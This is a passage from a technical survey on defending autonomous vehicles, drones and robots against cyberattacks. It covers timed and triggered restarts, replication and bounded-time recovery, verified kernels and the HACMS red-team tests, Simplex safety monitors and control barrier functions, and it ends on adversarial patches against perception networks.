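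The team tested the idea on an engine control unit, which times fuel injection and ignition, connected to a real motorcycle engine. The unit needs about 20 milliseconds to start up and another 39 to synchronise with the engine's rotation. The engine kept running even when the unit restarted every 125 milliseconds, although on these figures the unit would have been working only about half the time. The engine had no load, so the test does not show how a car would behave on a hill.

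A quadcopter was harder because an ordinary reboot of its flight controller took about 1.5 seconds, and the drone often crashed. Preparing data took up most of that time, so the team saved a snapshot of the memory after startup and restored it at each reset, which took three milliseconds. The drone then flew almost normally with a reset every second. At shorter intervals it began to wobble, and most of the 20 students who watched videos of the flights could see this at an interval somewhere between one second and half a second.

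If a car's steering computer restarted every second, it could regain control before the 1.2-second deadline calculated earlier for the gentle swerve, but not before the 0.55-second deadline for the sharp one. Arroyo and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers only whether a machine remains stable through the resets, not how far an attacker could push it between them.

### Restarts timed by the danger

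Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*, do make that calculation, and repeat it after every restart. Their design works in a cycle:

1. A separate hardware timer restarts the computer, which loads its software from read-only memory.
2. The computer keeps its outside connections closed and runs a simple safety controller that stabilises the machine.
3. At the same time, it calculates how long the machine would stay safe and recoverable if an attacker took over and used the motors in the worst possible way.
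4. It sets the timer so that the next restart will finish before that period ends. The timer then ignores all further instructions until it goes off.
5. The computer opens its connections and resumes its mission.

The attacker can take over the entire computer in step 5 but cannot stop the timer. If the machine is close to danger after a restart, the safety controller keeps working until there is enough time for another cycle.

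Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a laboratory model of a helicopter with two motors. In its safest position, the helicopter could withstand 1.23 seconds of hostile control. A restart took up to 0.39 seconds, which left at most 0.84 seconds for the mission. On average, the mission software was available only 51.2% of the time. A simulated warehouse heating system could withstand up to 6,235 seconds of hostile control, and its mission software was available 99.9% of the time.

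In the harshest test, the attacker switched off the helicopter's motors as soon as each mission phase began. The helicopter stayed safe, never hitting the surface below, but it lacked liveness (it made no progress).

A car's deadline is closer to the helicopter's than to the warehouse's. If a car had 0.55 seconds to respond in a sharp swerve and took as long to restart, it could drive normally for at most 0.16 seconds between restarts. The team also tried running the safety controller in a protected part of the processor, where it can take over within 12 microseconds without a restart. This raised the helicopter's availability to 85.1%, but malicious code elsewhere on the computer survives until the next full restart, which happens only occasionally.

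### What survives a restart

A restart removes the attacker's code but not the flaw that let it in. If the attacker can still reach the car, the same attack will work again. An attacker who has to be near the car may get only one or two chances, but one who attacks over the internet can try again after every restart.

Some malicious code also survives a restart. In *Enabling Secure Boot for Real-Time Restart-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues point out that restart-based designs do not stop an attacker from altering the stored software, which the computer then loads at every restart. They propose secure boot, in which the computer checks that the stored software is genuine before running it. Abdi and colleagues avoid the problem by using read-only memory that nobody can change without physical access to the machine. This is very secure, but it rules out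 over-the-air patches, so each fix would need a visit to a garage.

Restarts do not protect against false signals from outside. A clean computer will still use a false satellite position if it receives one. Both teams exclude such attacks from their threat models.

Frequent restarts also cause practical problems. A computer that restarts every second may never finish logging in to a remote service. Abdi and colleagues limit their restart-based design to controllers that can compute each command from current measurements alone. That would exclude the planner of a self-driving car, which has to keep track of a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van.

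### Restarts triggered by an attack

The alternative is to restart only after a fault or an attack. Niu, Sahabandu and colleagues analyse controllers designed to crash and reboot in this way, and model the resulting trade-off between security and availability. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* derives conditions under which several designs of this general kind keep a machine safe, and uses the lateral control of a Boeing 747 as its example.

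A triggered restart interrupts the vehicle less often, but each interruption still has to be short. In *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Li, Wang and Zhang measured restart times on the Jackal, a small wheeled robot. Rebooting the whole system took 87.3 seconds, and restarting only the control program took 3.56 seconds. The robot strayed more than 0.4 metres from its path if recovery took longer than 0.2 seconds.

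The Gecko system (2025) deals with attacks that corrupt a program's memory, for example by sending it more data than it has room for. Gecko divides the program into compartments, roughly one per task. Built-in checks raise an alarm if the program makes a jump that its code does not allow, if an important value changes without a legitimate command, or if a task runs for too long. Gecko then traces the attack back to the compartment that received the malicious input, replaces that compartment with a simpler one, and restores the program's memory from a snapshot taken just after startup, before any outside input arrived.

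Restoring memory does not restore the settings of sensors and motors, which an attacker may also have changed. Setting up these devices again can take several seconds. Gecko therefore blocks unauthorised changes to their settings while the vehicle is operating, so the settings are still correct after an attack.

The team tested Gecko on the Jackal and on a drone running the ArduPilot autopilot. The software ran on real onboard computers, but the vehicles' movements were simulated.

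| | ArduPilot drone | Jackal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time after the alarm | 15.1 ms | 35.4 ms |
| Tasks that met their deadlines with Gecko | 35 of 39 | 5 of 6 |
| Tasks that met their deadlines with a program restart | 1 of 39 | 1 of 6 |
| Average distance from path, no attack | 0.12 m | 0.03 m |
| Average distance from path, attack without a replacement compartment | 39.98 m | 0.51 m |
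| Extra computing time in normal operation | 8.28% | 7.52% |

Each task that missed a deadline did so only once. In a test, an attack made a real robotic arm slam into a table. With Gecko, the software recovered in 8.71 milliseconds and returned the arm to its starting position.

Unlike a plain restart, Gecko closes the attacker's way in, but the program loses whatever the compromised part did. When the attack came through the user interface, the replacement returned fixed values and both vehicles completed their missions. Losing the inertial sensors was more serious for the drone, which broke off its mission and went back to land. When the replacement instead played back sensor readings from an earlier flight, the drone finished its mission. This worked in simulation, where one flight is much like another, but it would probably fail in gusty wind.

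The snapshot causes a similar problem. It records the vehicle's state at startup, so a drone may come out of recovery with its altitude set to zero while it is high in the air. ArduPilot and the Jackal already have routines that correct such inconsistencies, but Li and colleagues warn that adding them to other software could take considerable expertise.

The recovery times are short enough even for a sharp swerve, but they are measured from the alarm, so the result depends on whether and how quickly the detector raises it. Gecko's checks work without advance knowledge of the flaw, and memory errors are a common type of flaw. But the checks do not detect harmful commands sent in the correct format. Gecko also depends on the operating system being secure, because an attacker who controls it could switch Gecko off.

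A simpler design replaces altered software without restarting anything. Tsai and Hariri, in *Intelligent Obstacle Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles Under Security Threats*, gave a one-tenth-scale car a program that regularly calculates a digital fingerprint of its perception software and settings. If the fingerprint changes, the car switches to a trusted backup. In one attack, altered settings made the car ignore stop signs. The defence raised the success rate from zero to over 90%, with five trials for each condition. It worked less reliably at higher speeds. At 1.75 m/s, equivalent to 63 km/h for a full-size car, the defended car responded successfully to a pedestrian only once. Checking the fingerprint more often might help, because a faster car travels further between checks.

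### Copies that vote and copies that check

Another approach is to run the same task on several computers, so that the vehicle does not depend on any one of them. Designers can use the copies in different ways, and the number they need depends on what they assume about the rest of the system. In the table, *f* is the number of copies an attacker may control.

| Method | Copies needed | For *f* = 1 | For *f* = 2 | Main assumption |
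|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 | A trusted component counts the votes |
| Agreement among the copies | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 | No trusted component, and messages may be late |
| Detection and exclusion | *f* + 1 | 2 | 3 | Messages arrive on time, and briefly wrong outputs do no harm |

Voting and agreement mask an attack by keeping the vehicle from ever acting on a wrong output. If the vote counter is trusted, the correct copies only have to outnumber the compromised ones, as with the three speed sensors discussed earlier.

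Without a trusted counter, the copies have to agree among themselves, and a compromised copy can send conflicting messages to the others, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. If messages may also be late, a computer cannot distinguish a slow copy from one that will never reply. With *n* copies, of which up to *f* may be compromised, it can safely wait for only *n* − *f* replies, because the other *f* may never come. But the missing replies may belong to correct copies that are merely slow, so *f* of the replies it received could be false. The remaining *n* − 2*f* correct replies must outnumber the false ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

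Detection needs fewer copies because it only has to reveal a wrong output. If at most *f* of *f* + 1 copies are compromised, at least one is correct, and its output will differ from any wrong one. The vehicle may briefly act on the wrong output until it identifies which copy to exclude.

Designers have traditionally thought that masking needs too many resources for cars, whose control units often have cheap, slow processors, but this may be changing. *Intrusion Resilience Systems for Modern Vehicles* proposes running a vehicle application on several control units that must agree before they act, and argues that newer car networks make this plausible. Its tests used a simulated network. Kozhaya, Decouchant and colleagues (2021), in *PISTIS*, describe a masking protocol with delays of a few milliseconds even when many messages get lost. That would be a small part of the time available in a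 swerve. Roth and Haeberlen, in *Do Not Overpay for Fault Tolerance!*, say that designers sometimes choose a more powerful protocol than they need, and that the agreement problem has trivial solutions in many common real-time systems.

### Bounded-time recovery

Chen, Xiao and colleagues, in *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule*, turn detection and exclusion into a guarantee called bounded-time recovery. Whenever another computer starts to misbehave, the system's outputs may be wrong for at most *R* seconds. If *R* is zero, this is much the same as masking. If *R* has no upper limit, the system only has to recover eventually, and a car could hit a wall before it does.

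An obvious choice for *R* is *D*, the length of time that the machine can withstand wrong outputs before damage occurs. But an attacker who controls several computers can have them misbehave in turn, each one starting as the system recovers from the last. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend

*R* = *D*/*f*

where *f* is now the number of computers that may fall. If damage follows 1.5 seconds of wrong outputs and two computers may fall in turn, *R* is 0.75 seconds. With *R* set to 1.5 seconds, the attacker could cause three seconds of wrong outputs, twice as long as the machine can withstand. For a car that has 0.55 seconds in a sharp swerve, two computers leave 0.275 seconds for each recovery, which has to cover detection as well as the repair.

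The proposed system prepares most of its response in advance. Before the vehicle goes into service, a planner decides which computer runs each task and where the copies go, making a separate plan for every combination of failed computers it has to cover. As computers fail, the system drops less important tasks to keep more important ones running, so an aircraft might give up its in-flight entertainment to keep its flight controls. Because the plans already exist, the system doesn't need a central scheduler, which would be an obvious target, or complex calculations during an attack.

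The number of plans grows quickly with the number of failures they cover. A car with 100 control units needs one plan for normal operation, 100 for the loss of any one unit and 4,950 for the loss of any two, or 5,051 in all. Covering up to three losses would take 166,751 plans. The plans also depend on each other. If the first failure moves a task to a computer with only one fast connection and the next failure cuts it, the system may be unable to move the task again in time. The planner therefore has to look ahead, which Chen and colleagues compare to playing chess.

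While the vehicle is operating, a fault detector compares the outputs of the copies. It has to produce evidence that every other computer can check for itself, because a compromised computer could falsely report that a correct one is faulty. For example, if computers sign their messages, a signed output that does not follow from the signed inputs proves that the sender is faulty.

It is harder to prove that a computer failed to send a message. If computer A reports that B sent nothing, either may be compromised. Chen and colleagues suggest letting either computer report a problem with their connection without proof. The system then stops using that connection. A computer with problems reported on many of its connections is probably compromised.

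The evidence must reach the other computers quickly, even if an attacker floods the network with false accusations. The system reserves some computing time and network capacity for evidence. Each computer checks evidence before passing it on, and a signed false accusation counts as evidence against the computer that signed it.

Finally, each computer switches to the plan for the failures it knows about. The computers do not need to vote on this, because the list of failed computers only gets longer, so once they have all received the same evidence, they have the same list and choose the same plan. Some may briefly follow the old plan while others follow the new one, and this time counts towards the *R* seconds.

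### REBOUND

The paper by Chen and colleagues only sketched the method and left several problems unsolved, including how to guarantee that detection finishes on time. Gandhi, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *Bounded-time recovery for distributed real-time systems*, first built a version for computers that crash, which are easier to handle because they don't send false messages. *REBOUND* (2021) extended the method to computers under an attacker's control.

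REBOUND detects the faulty computers, excludes them, and moves or drops tasks as needed. It can take useful action even if most of the computers are compromised, when a majority vote would produce the attacker's result. It relies on evidence that anyone can check, so a majority doesn't have to agree. The University of Pennsylvania's *Resilient Execution with Bounded-Time Recovery (REBOUND)* states that the project aims for guarantees without knowing in advance what an attack will look like or which computers it will hit, which is close to a definition of defence against unforeseen attacks.

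*BTR for CPS*, another page from the project, describes a simulation of a slightly modified Volvo XC90 network in which an attack disrupted the cruise control at 65 mph. With REBOUND, the car behaved incorrectly for only tens of milliseconds. Cruise control is an easy case, since 50 milliseconds of unintended acceleration at 2 m/s² changes a car's speed by 0.1 m/s. But the same recovery time would also be within the 0.275 seconds calculated above for steering.

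Cai and Phan (2025) note in *GeoShield* that REBOUND's result depends on a reliable network, where messages always arrive on time. They designed GeoShield for systems such as railways, whose parts communicate over long, unreliable connections. REBOUND's assumption is more reasonable for the wiring inside one car, though an attacker who can disrupt that wiring could make it false.

Detection by comparison also requires the copies to produce the same output from the same input. This is easy for a cruise control calculation, but may be difficult for perception software that runs on different processors and gives slightly different results on each. If all copies receive the same false sensor reading, they will agree on the wrong answer. Moving a task to another computer does not help if the attacker controls the only computer connected to the brakes.

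### Why identical copies can fail together

These numbers of copies are enough only if the attacker controls at most *f* of them. Identical copies share every flaw, so an attacker who can send the same malicious input to all of them can cause a common-mode failure. Accidental faults can also cause one. According to Arroyo and colleagues, Boeing introduced staggered resets on the 787 because a software error could reset all the flight control systems at once.

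One remedy is to have separate teams write different versions of the same program. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one version. With three identical copies, the chance of defeating a majority vote is also 1%. With three independent versions, the attacker needs flaws in at least two, and the chance falls to about 0.03%. But teams that work from the same specification or use the same software libraries may make the same mistakes. If one in ten usable flaws is common to all the versions, the attacker's chance is at least 0.1%. That is still about a tenth of the chance with identical copies, but more than three times the chance with fully independent versions.

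Li and colleagues consider this approach resource-intensive because the vehicle has to run several versions at once. Developers also have to write, test and patch each version. A carmaker that already struggles to deliver one patch to all its models would find it hard to maintain three versions of each safety-critical program. Separately written versions can also give slightly different but equally valid answers, so the vote has to tolerate small disagreements, and an attacker may be able to exploit that tolerance.

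### Software that keeps changing

A computer can also create variety automatically, by rearranging a program's memory or switching between versions while the vehicle is operating. Engineers call this a moving-target defence. An attack that depends on the position of a piece of code will fail once that code has moved, although the flaw itself remains. START, the automatic repair system described earlier, rearranges the autopilot in this way before each mission. YOLO does something similar at each reset, so an attacker cannot simply repeat a successful attack.

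On the engine control unit, Arroyo and colleagues kept two copies of the program in memory and chose between them at random at every function call. This made the software 2.13 times slower, mostly because generating random numbers took time. The engine still ran normally because the software had plenty of time to spare, but a perception program that already uses most of its computer's capacity could not keep up if it were slowed this much. On the quadcopter, the team used a much simpler method, placing new random values in memory at each reset to detect one common type of attack. This barely slowed the software, but it provided far less variety than the method used on the engine control unit.

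Li and colleagues object that even if randomisation stops an attacker from taking control, the program may still crash. An attack that misses its target can still corrupt the memory. Randomisation is an improvement if the vehicle can restart the program within milliseconds. If a restart takes 3.56 seconds, as on the Jackal, randomisation does not hinder an attacker who only wants to disable the vehicle.

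Research on moving-target defences for cars is scarce. Sahoo, Mukwaya and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Virtualized Security Framework for CAVs*, found only a handful of earlier studies that vary a vehicle's code. They wrote three versions of a function that combines data from several lidar sensors, one each in C++, Python and Java. Too much input could corrupt the C++ version's memory. The researchers showed that switching to another version prevents an attacker from exploiting weaknesses specific to one language. A learning program chose when to switch and which version to use, balancing security and uptime against the computing power required.

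With the better of two learning methods, the function was available 98.66% of the time despite intrusions, which leaves an average of about 48 seconds without it in every hour. A car could perhaps get through many short gaps by inertia, but not a single gap of 48 seconds, and the average does not show which occurred. The prototype ran on a cloud computing platform instead of a car's own computer, so its overhead may be different in a car. If the Java or Python version is safe from the memory flaw and fast enough, a carmaker might do better to use it all the time. Switching between versions is worthwhile mainly when every version is likely to have its own flaws.

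Even versions with no flaws in common follow the same specification. If it requires the program to obey correctly formatted requests to brake, an attacker who forges one will make every version brake.

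## Limiting what a compromised component can do

A forged command to brake does no harm if a barrier between the attacker and the brakes blocks it. Designers can build such barriers in before the vehicle goes on sale, without knowing how an attacker will get in. For example, if the camera software cannot write to the steering software's memory, an attacker who controls the camera software cannot use it to change that memory, whether they got in through a supplier, a USB stick or an unknown bug. Because these barriers limit the consequences of an attack, they do not need a list of known attacks. Critics say static defences cannot cope with unforeseen attacks, which is a fair criticism of defences that rely on such a list but not of these barriers.

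Isolation limits which parts of the vehicle a compromised program can reach. Checks on commands limit what the program can make the vehicle do.

### Isolation and verified kernels

Programs on the same computer share its memory, and the operating system's kernel isolates them from each other. The kernel has full control of the hardware, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can control everything on the computer. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, and at that rate 20 million lines would contain 20,000 to 60,000 bugs.

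A separation kernel divides the computer into partitions and controls the messages between them, and does little else. seL4, a kernel that can do this, has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. A program on seL4 needs a token called a capability for everything it uses, such as a block of memory or a message channel. A program without a capability for the steering software's memory cannot change that memory, even if an attacker has completely rewritten the program. A partition can also hold a whole copy of Linux, so engineers can confine old software instead of replacing it.

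seL4's developers wrote a specification of how the kernel should respond to every request, then proved that its C code always follows the specification. A separate program checked each step of the proof. Further proofs show that no program can gain more authority than the designers' access policy gives it, or change data that the policy forbids it to change. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input, including those that no attacker has tried yet.

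Proofs on this scale take a lot of work. According to Heiser, the original proof of correctness took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, and the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code, a proof for the 100 million lines in a self-driving car would take about 130,000 person-years. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs may greatly reduce this work, but people would still have to specify what the software should do.

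Memory-safe languages can protect code outside the kernel with less overhead. They prevent the kind of memory corruption that the Gecko system repairs, but they do not ensure that a program's results are correct.

### The HACMS tests

The US defence research agency DARPA tested these methods together in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. In each round, a red team of professional testers had six weeks to try to break into the vehicles, with full access to the source code and design documents. Physical access and hardware attacks were out of scope. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because they can hit many vehicles at once.

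At the start, the red team took over the quadcopter in flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the team could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a new memory-safe language, and proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The red team tried again and could not break in.

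In the next test, the engineers assumed that an attack had already succeeded. They added an unverified camera program, which ran on Linux in its own seL4 partition, and gave the red team administrator rights there. Over six weeks, the team could neither get out of the partition nor disrupt the vehicle's operation. During one flight, the team attacked from inside the partition and destroyed the camera program, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working.

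In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its main mission computer. The safety pilot did not touch the controls. On an earlier flight, the pilot had noticed no difference in handling between the old and new software, so the protection did not noticeably slow the helicopter's responses.

*The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of Draper Laboratory's red team, credits the programme with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but states that vulnerabilities remained at the end. An aircraft crossed its geofence, a boundary that its software was supposed to enforce. The testers also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Communications also remained vulnerable, since DARPA had left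 much of their security out of scope.

Summarising the programme in a later keynote, Fisher (2025) said that skilled red teams were "unable to compromise" the hardened platform. The two accounts are compatible if "compromise" means taking over the protected software. Draper Laboratory attributes the geofence and braking failures to weak specifications, so the software may have done exactly what its designers specified and still endangered anyone in front of the vehicle.

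### What isolation leaves open

Much of the helicopter's software remained unverified, including the networking code and the camera's whole Linux partition, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The mission software was memory-safe, but nobody had proved that it did its job correctly. The final step, from the kernel proofs to the security of the whole system, was an informal argument.

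The kernel proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly and that about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Heiser adds that the proofs cover only a single processor core, although a self-driving car's main computer usually has many. The proofs also do not rule out information leaks through timing.

Fisher and colleagues give an example of how such assumptions can fail. A testing tool found bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. The tool found no errors in the verified part after about six years of processor time, though it found errors in the same part of every other compiler it tested. Similarly, seL4's release notes of July 2026 report a fix for a potential kernel crash on older Arm processors. The flaw was in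 cache operations, which the proofs assume work correctly.

Suri warned that attackers can learn what to break from a clearly stated assumption. In both of these cases, engineers also used the stated assumptions to decide where to look. Defenders probably gain more than attackers from having them written down, because a few thousand lines of assumptions are much easier to inspect than tens of millions of lines of unverified code.

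A more serious limitation is that isolated programs still have to communicate. On the helicopter, compromised camera software could at worst send false data to the mission software, which checked it. But the helicopter could fly without this camera, whereas a self-driving car uses its cameras to steer. Isolation would keep an attacker in the camera software from rewriting the steering program, but the attacker could still report an obstacle that does not exist. Isolation is better suited to attacks like the one on the Jeep, where the attackers got from the radio to the driving functions, because a car radio does not need to send commands to the engine.

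Carmakers are beginning to use verified kernels. Heiser reports that NIO has built seL4 into production cars since 2024, but that most successful projects so far have needed help from seL4's creators or specially trained staff. Isolation is becoming more important as carmakers replace many small control units with a few powerful computers. *REMIND* (Rosenstatter, Strandberg and colleagues, 2020) describes virtualisation, which gives each function its own simulated computer, as a key way to keep functions apart on these shared machines.

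Formal methods might also get patches out sooner. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) reports that testing a typical software upgrade on older weapon systems takes 12 to 18 months. DARPA and the US Air Force are applying formal tools to the MQ-9 Reaper drone, partly to shorten that testing.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

A car therefore also needs to check the commands that its driving software sends. Simplex is a widely used design for this, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for machines whose learned software is too complex to verify completely. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. At each control step:

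1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the vehicle could be after carrying out that command.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over until there is enough margin to switch back.

The monitor switches to the simple controller when a command would take the vehicle into a state from which that controller could not recover. It does not have to detect an attack, because it responds the same way whether the cause is a bug, a badly trained neural network or an intruder.

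Suppose the simple controller just brakes, and there is a stationary obstacle at a distance *d*. If the car is travelling at speed *v*, the switch and the brakes take a time *t* to act, and the car then slows at *a*, it can stop in time only if

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and another 33.3 metres before it stops. The monitor must therefore act before the gap falls below about 43 metres. This distance depends heavily on the conditions.

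| Change to the example | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 47 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 53 m |
| Braking at only 3 m/s², as on a slippery road | 77 m |
| Speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 90 m |

An attacker who controls the driving software can keep accelerating the vehicle until the brakes act, so the monitor has to allow for the worst command that can get through during that delay.

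The formula also shows how a poor model of braking, like the one in the HACMS ground vehicle, can cause a crash. If the monitor assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² but the road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres to stop. A monitor that waits until the gap is 43 metres to brake will let the car hit the obstacle at about 42 km/h, even if its software contains no errors. Always assuming 3 m/s² would prevent this, but the car would then have to keep much larger gaps on dry roads.

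Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this loss of performance. They point out that a Simplex system can give the high-performance controller freedom only in states from which engineers have certified that the simple controller can recover. Their design for mobile robots uses several verified controllers and calculates which states are recoverable in the current situation while the robot is moving. It kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when the high-performance controller was a neural network trained by imitation. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so it would use little of the time available even in a sharp swerve.

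An attack differs from an injected fault because an attacker can choose the worst possible command at the worst moment. This difference matters less for Simplex than for a detector, since the safety argument should cover any command from the untrusted controller. But the argument holds only if the attacker cannot alter the monitor, so Simplex needs isolation too. HACMS combined the two by using seL4 to protect the helicopter's geofence from tampering. The geofence kept the helicopter in its permitted area when its camera module contained malicious software.

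An attacker who cannot crash the car may still be able to make it useless. Compromised driving software could head for danger every time it regains control, so the simple controller would have to keep stepping in and the car would make no progress. After a few such interventions, the monitor should probably stop handing control back to that software. If the simple controller can only brake, the car will end up stopped in its lane, where traffic could hit it from behind.

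### Limits on actuators

A simpler barrier is a fixed limit on steering, braking or acceleration. It needs no prediction and very little software. However, it must be in the last component before the motor or brake, because an attacker can bypass an earlier limit by sending commands directly to the components after it.

The drawback is that emergency manoeuvres can look like attacks. At 20 m/s, a car that can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² moves two metres to the side in one second, over 20 metres of road. With a limit of 1 m/s², it needs two seconds and 40 metres, so it cannot swerve around a person 30 metres ahead. OpenPilot's braking limit of 3.5 m/s² would increase the stopping distance in the example from 43 to 67 metres. That braking limit is acceptable when a driver can press the pedal harder, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so.

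Designers can set different limits for different actions. Cars rarely need to accelerate hard to avoid a collision, so a tight limit on acceleration reduces safety only a little. For steering and braking, the car could normally keep to tight limits and relax them only when a separate sensor detects an obstacle. An attacker who took over the driving software would then also have to make that sensor report a false obstacle.

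### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a smoother intervention than either a fixed limit or a sudden switch. It is a formula that gives the vehicle's remaining safety margin, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. In the braking example, the margin *h* is the gap minus the distance the car needs to stop:

*h* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/2*a*

A filter then blocks any command that would make the margin shrink faster than a set fraction of its current size per second. If the fraction is one half, a margin of 40 metres may shrink by at most 20 metres per second, and a margin of 20 metres by at most 10. A margin of zero may not shrink at all. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore never loses all of it, provided the model is accurate and the car can always carry out at least one permitted command.

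At a steady 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, the margin shrinks by 20 metres per second, so the filter starts to slow the car when the margin is 40 metres, at a gap of about 83 metres. If an obstacle appears 63 metres ahead, the margin is only 20 metres and the filter requires braking of at least 2.6 m/s². If it appears at 43 metres, the filter requires about 5.2 m/s², which the car can still achieve. If it appears at 30 metres, the margin is already negative and the guarantee no longer applies, though the car should still brake as hard as it can.

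The filter changes the requested command only as much as necessary, so the driving software keeps some control during an intervention. Allowing the margin to shrink by a higher fraction per second delays the intervention. If the margin may shrink by twice its size per second, the filter first acts at about 53 metres and then has to brake more sharply. Jäger and colleagues point out that such filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle is moving, and can cause chattering, in which commands switch rapidly back and forth.

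### Monitors that receive false measurements

All these calculations depend on measurements. If an attacker adds 20 metres to the distance reading, the monitor in the braking example acts at a true gap of 23 metres instead of 43, and the car hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h. This happens even though the monitor and the simple controller both work correctly. A barrier function that used the same reading would fail in a similar way.

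A monitor with its own sensor is much harder to deceive, as the emergency braking in the OpenPilot simulations showed. Perception Simplex, an earlier design cited in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), aims for verifiable collision avoidance even when obstacle detection is faulty.

If the car has several distance sensors, the monitor can use the shortest distance that any of them reports. An attacker then has to deceive all of them to hide an obstacle, but only one to make the car brake unnecessarily. Using the median makes false stops harder to cause, but an attacker who controls most of the sensors can still hide an obstacle. The choice depends on how dangerous a false stop is, so the shortest distance suits a warehouse robot better than a car on a motorway. Another option is to allow only commands that are safe in every state that is possible given the sensor readings, as the drone's secure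 filter did.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens both drones protected only by HACMS methods and those protected only by a runtime monitor. This supports combining isolation with monitoring, though the combination still needs at least one trustworthy measurement of whatever it is supposed to keep safe.

### Groups of robots

A group of robots is harder to protect than a single robot because each one's safety depends partly on the others. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a position paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, proposes extending the Simplex idea to fleets. A simpler, predictable system would supervise each complex one, and no component would trust another by default.

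The paper's main example is a 500-drone show in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical glitch, as many as 440 of the drones attempted emergency landings in a river, and almost 350 were lost. No attacker was involved and nobody was hurt. An emergency landing is a sensible fallback over a field, but over water it destroys an electric drone. The river may still have been the better choice if the alternative was to land among spectators. A monitor therefore needs data on what is below the drone to choose a fallback. When many drones share the same fallback, one mistake in choosing it can affect nearly all of them.

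TII warns that the complexity of monitoring a fleet grows exponentially with its size. This is true if designers try to cover every combination of healthy and compromised drones, since ten drones have 1,024 combinations. If each drone only has to keep clear of its nearest neighbours, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of drones.

Keeping clear of a neighbouring drone is much harder if an attacker controls it. Suppose two drones fly towards each other at 10 m/s, and each can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. Each needs 15 metres to stop, so a gap of 30 metres is enough if both brake. If the compromised drone keeps going, the other cannot avoid a collision by braking and has to move aside. It also has to measure the distance itself, because the compromised drone can report a false position by radio.

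TII also wants to use machine learning in the supervising system, for example to detect intrusions and find safe landing sites. This could help in situations that fixed rules do not cover. But a learned monitor is difficult to verify, whereas engineers trust the monitor in Simplex because it is simple. A safer design might use machine learning to suggest a landing site and a small verified program to enforce limits on speed, distance and permitted area.

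## Attacks on perception models that were not seen in training

A self-driving car's perception software is a neural network that learned to recognise cars, people and signs from labelled images. A printed pattern stuck on a stop sign can make the network misread the sign, even when the camera works correctly and nobody has tampered with the software. There is no malicious code to remove by restarting, and often no impossible motion to detect with a residual.

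Such a pattern is an adversarial patch, like those the OpenPilot simulations imitated. In their Lancaster University survey of vision-based autonomous systems, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues trace this research to 2013, when researchers found that digital changes too small for people to notice could mislead a neural network. Patches are visible, but passers-by may take them for decoration or vandalism and have no reason to report them.

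### What adversarial training covers

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each training step, a program searches for the disturbance that most misleads the current model, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, developers look for the model settings *θ* that minimise

average over images *x* of [ max over *δ* in *S* of loss(*θ*, *x* + *δ*) ]

Here *δ* is a disturbance, the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and *S* is the set of disturbances the developers chose to train against. A common choice for *S* is all changes of at most 8 per pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

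There is no particular reason to expect the model to resist anything outside *S*. Suppose a sticker covers 2% of an image and changes those pixels by 200 levels. The sticker is outside *S* because each pixel it covers changes by far more than the eight levels *S* allows, even though the average change over the whole image is only four levels per pixel.

Training against one type of disturbance can make a model worse at handling another. For example, suppose two simple models recognise a stop sign by adding up points from visual clues, and detect the sign only if the total is above zero. Model A uses 100 faint clues worth one point each, and model B uses ten strong clues worth ten points each, so both score 100 on a clean image. A slight disturbance that takes one point from every clue reduces A's score to zero but B's only to 90. Training against slight disturbances therefore favours B, even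 though a sticker that hides ten clues would reduce B's score to zero and A's only to 90. Real networks are much more complicated, but the same conflict can arise in them.

### Measuring robustness to unseen attacks

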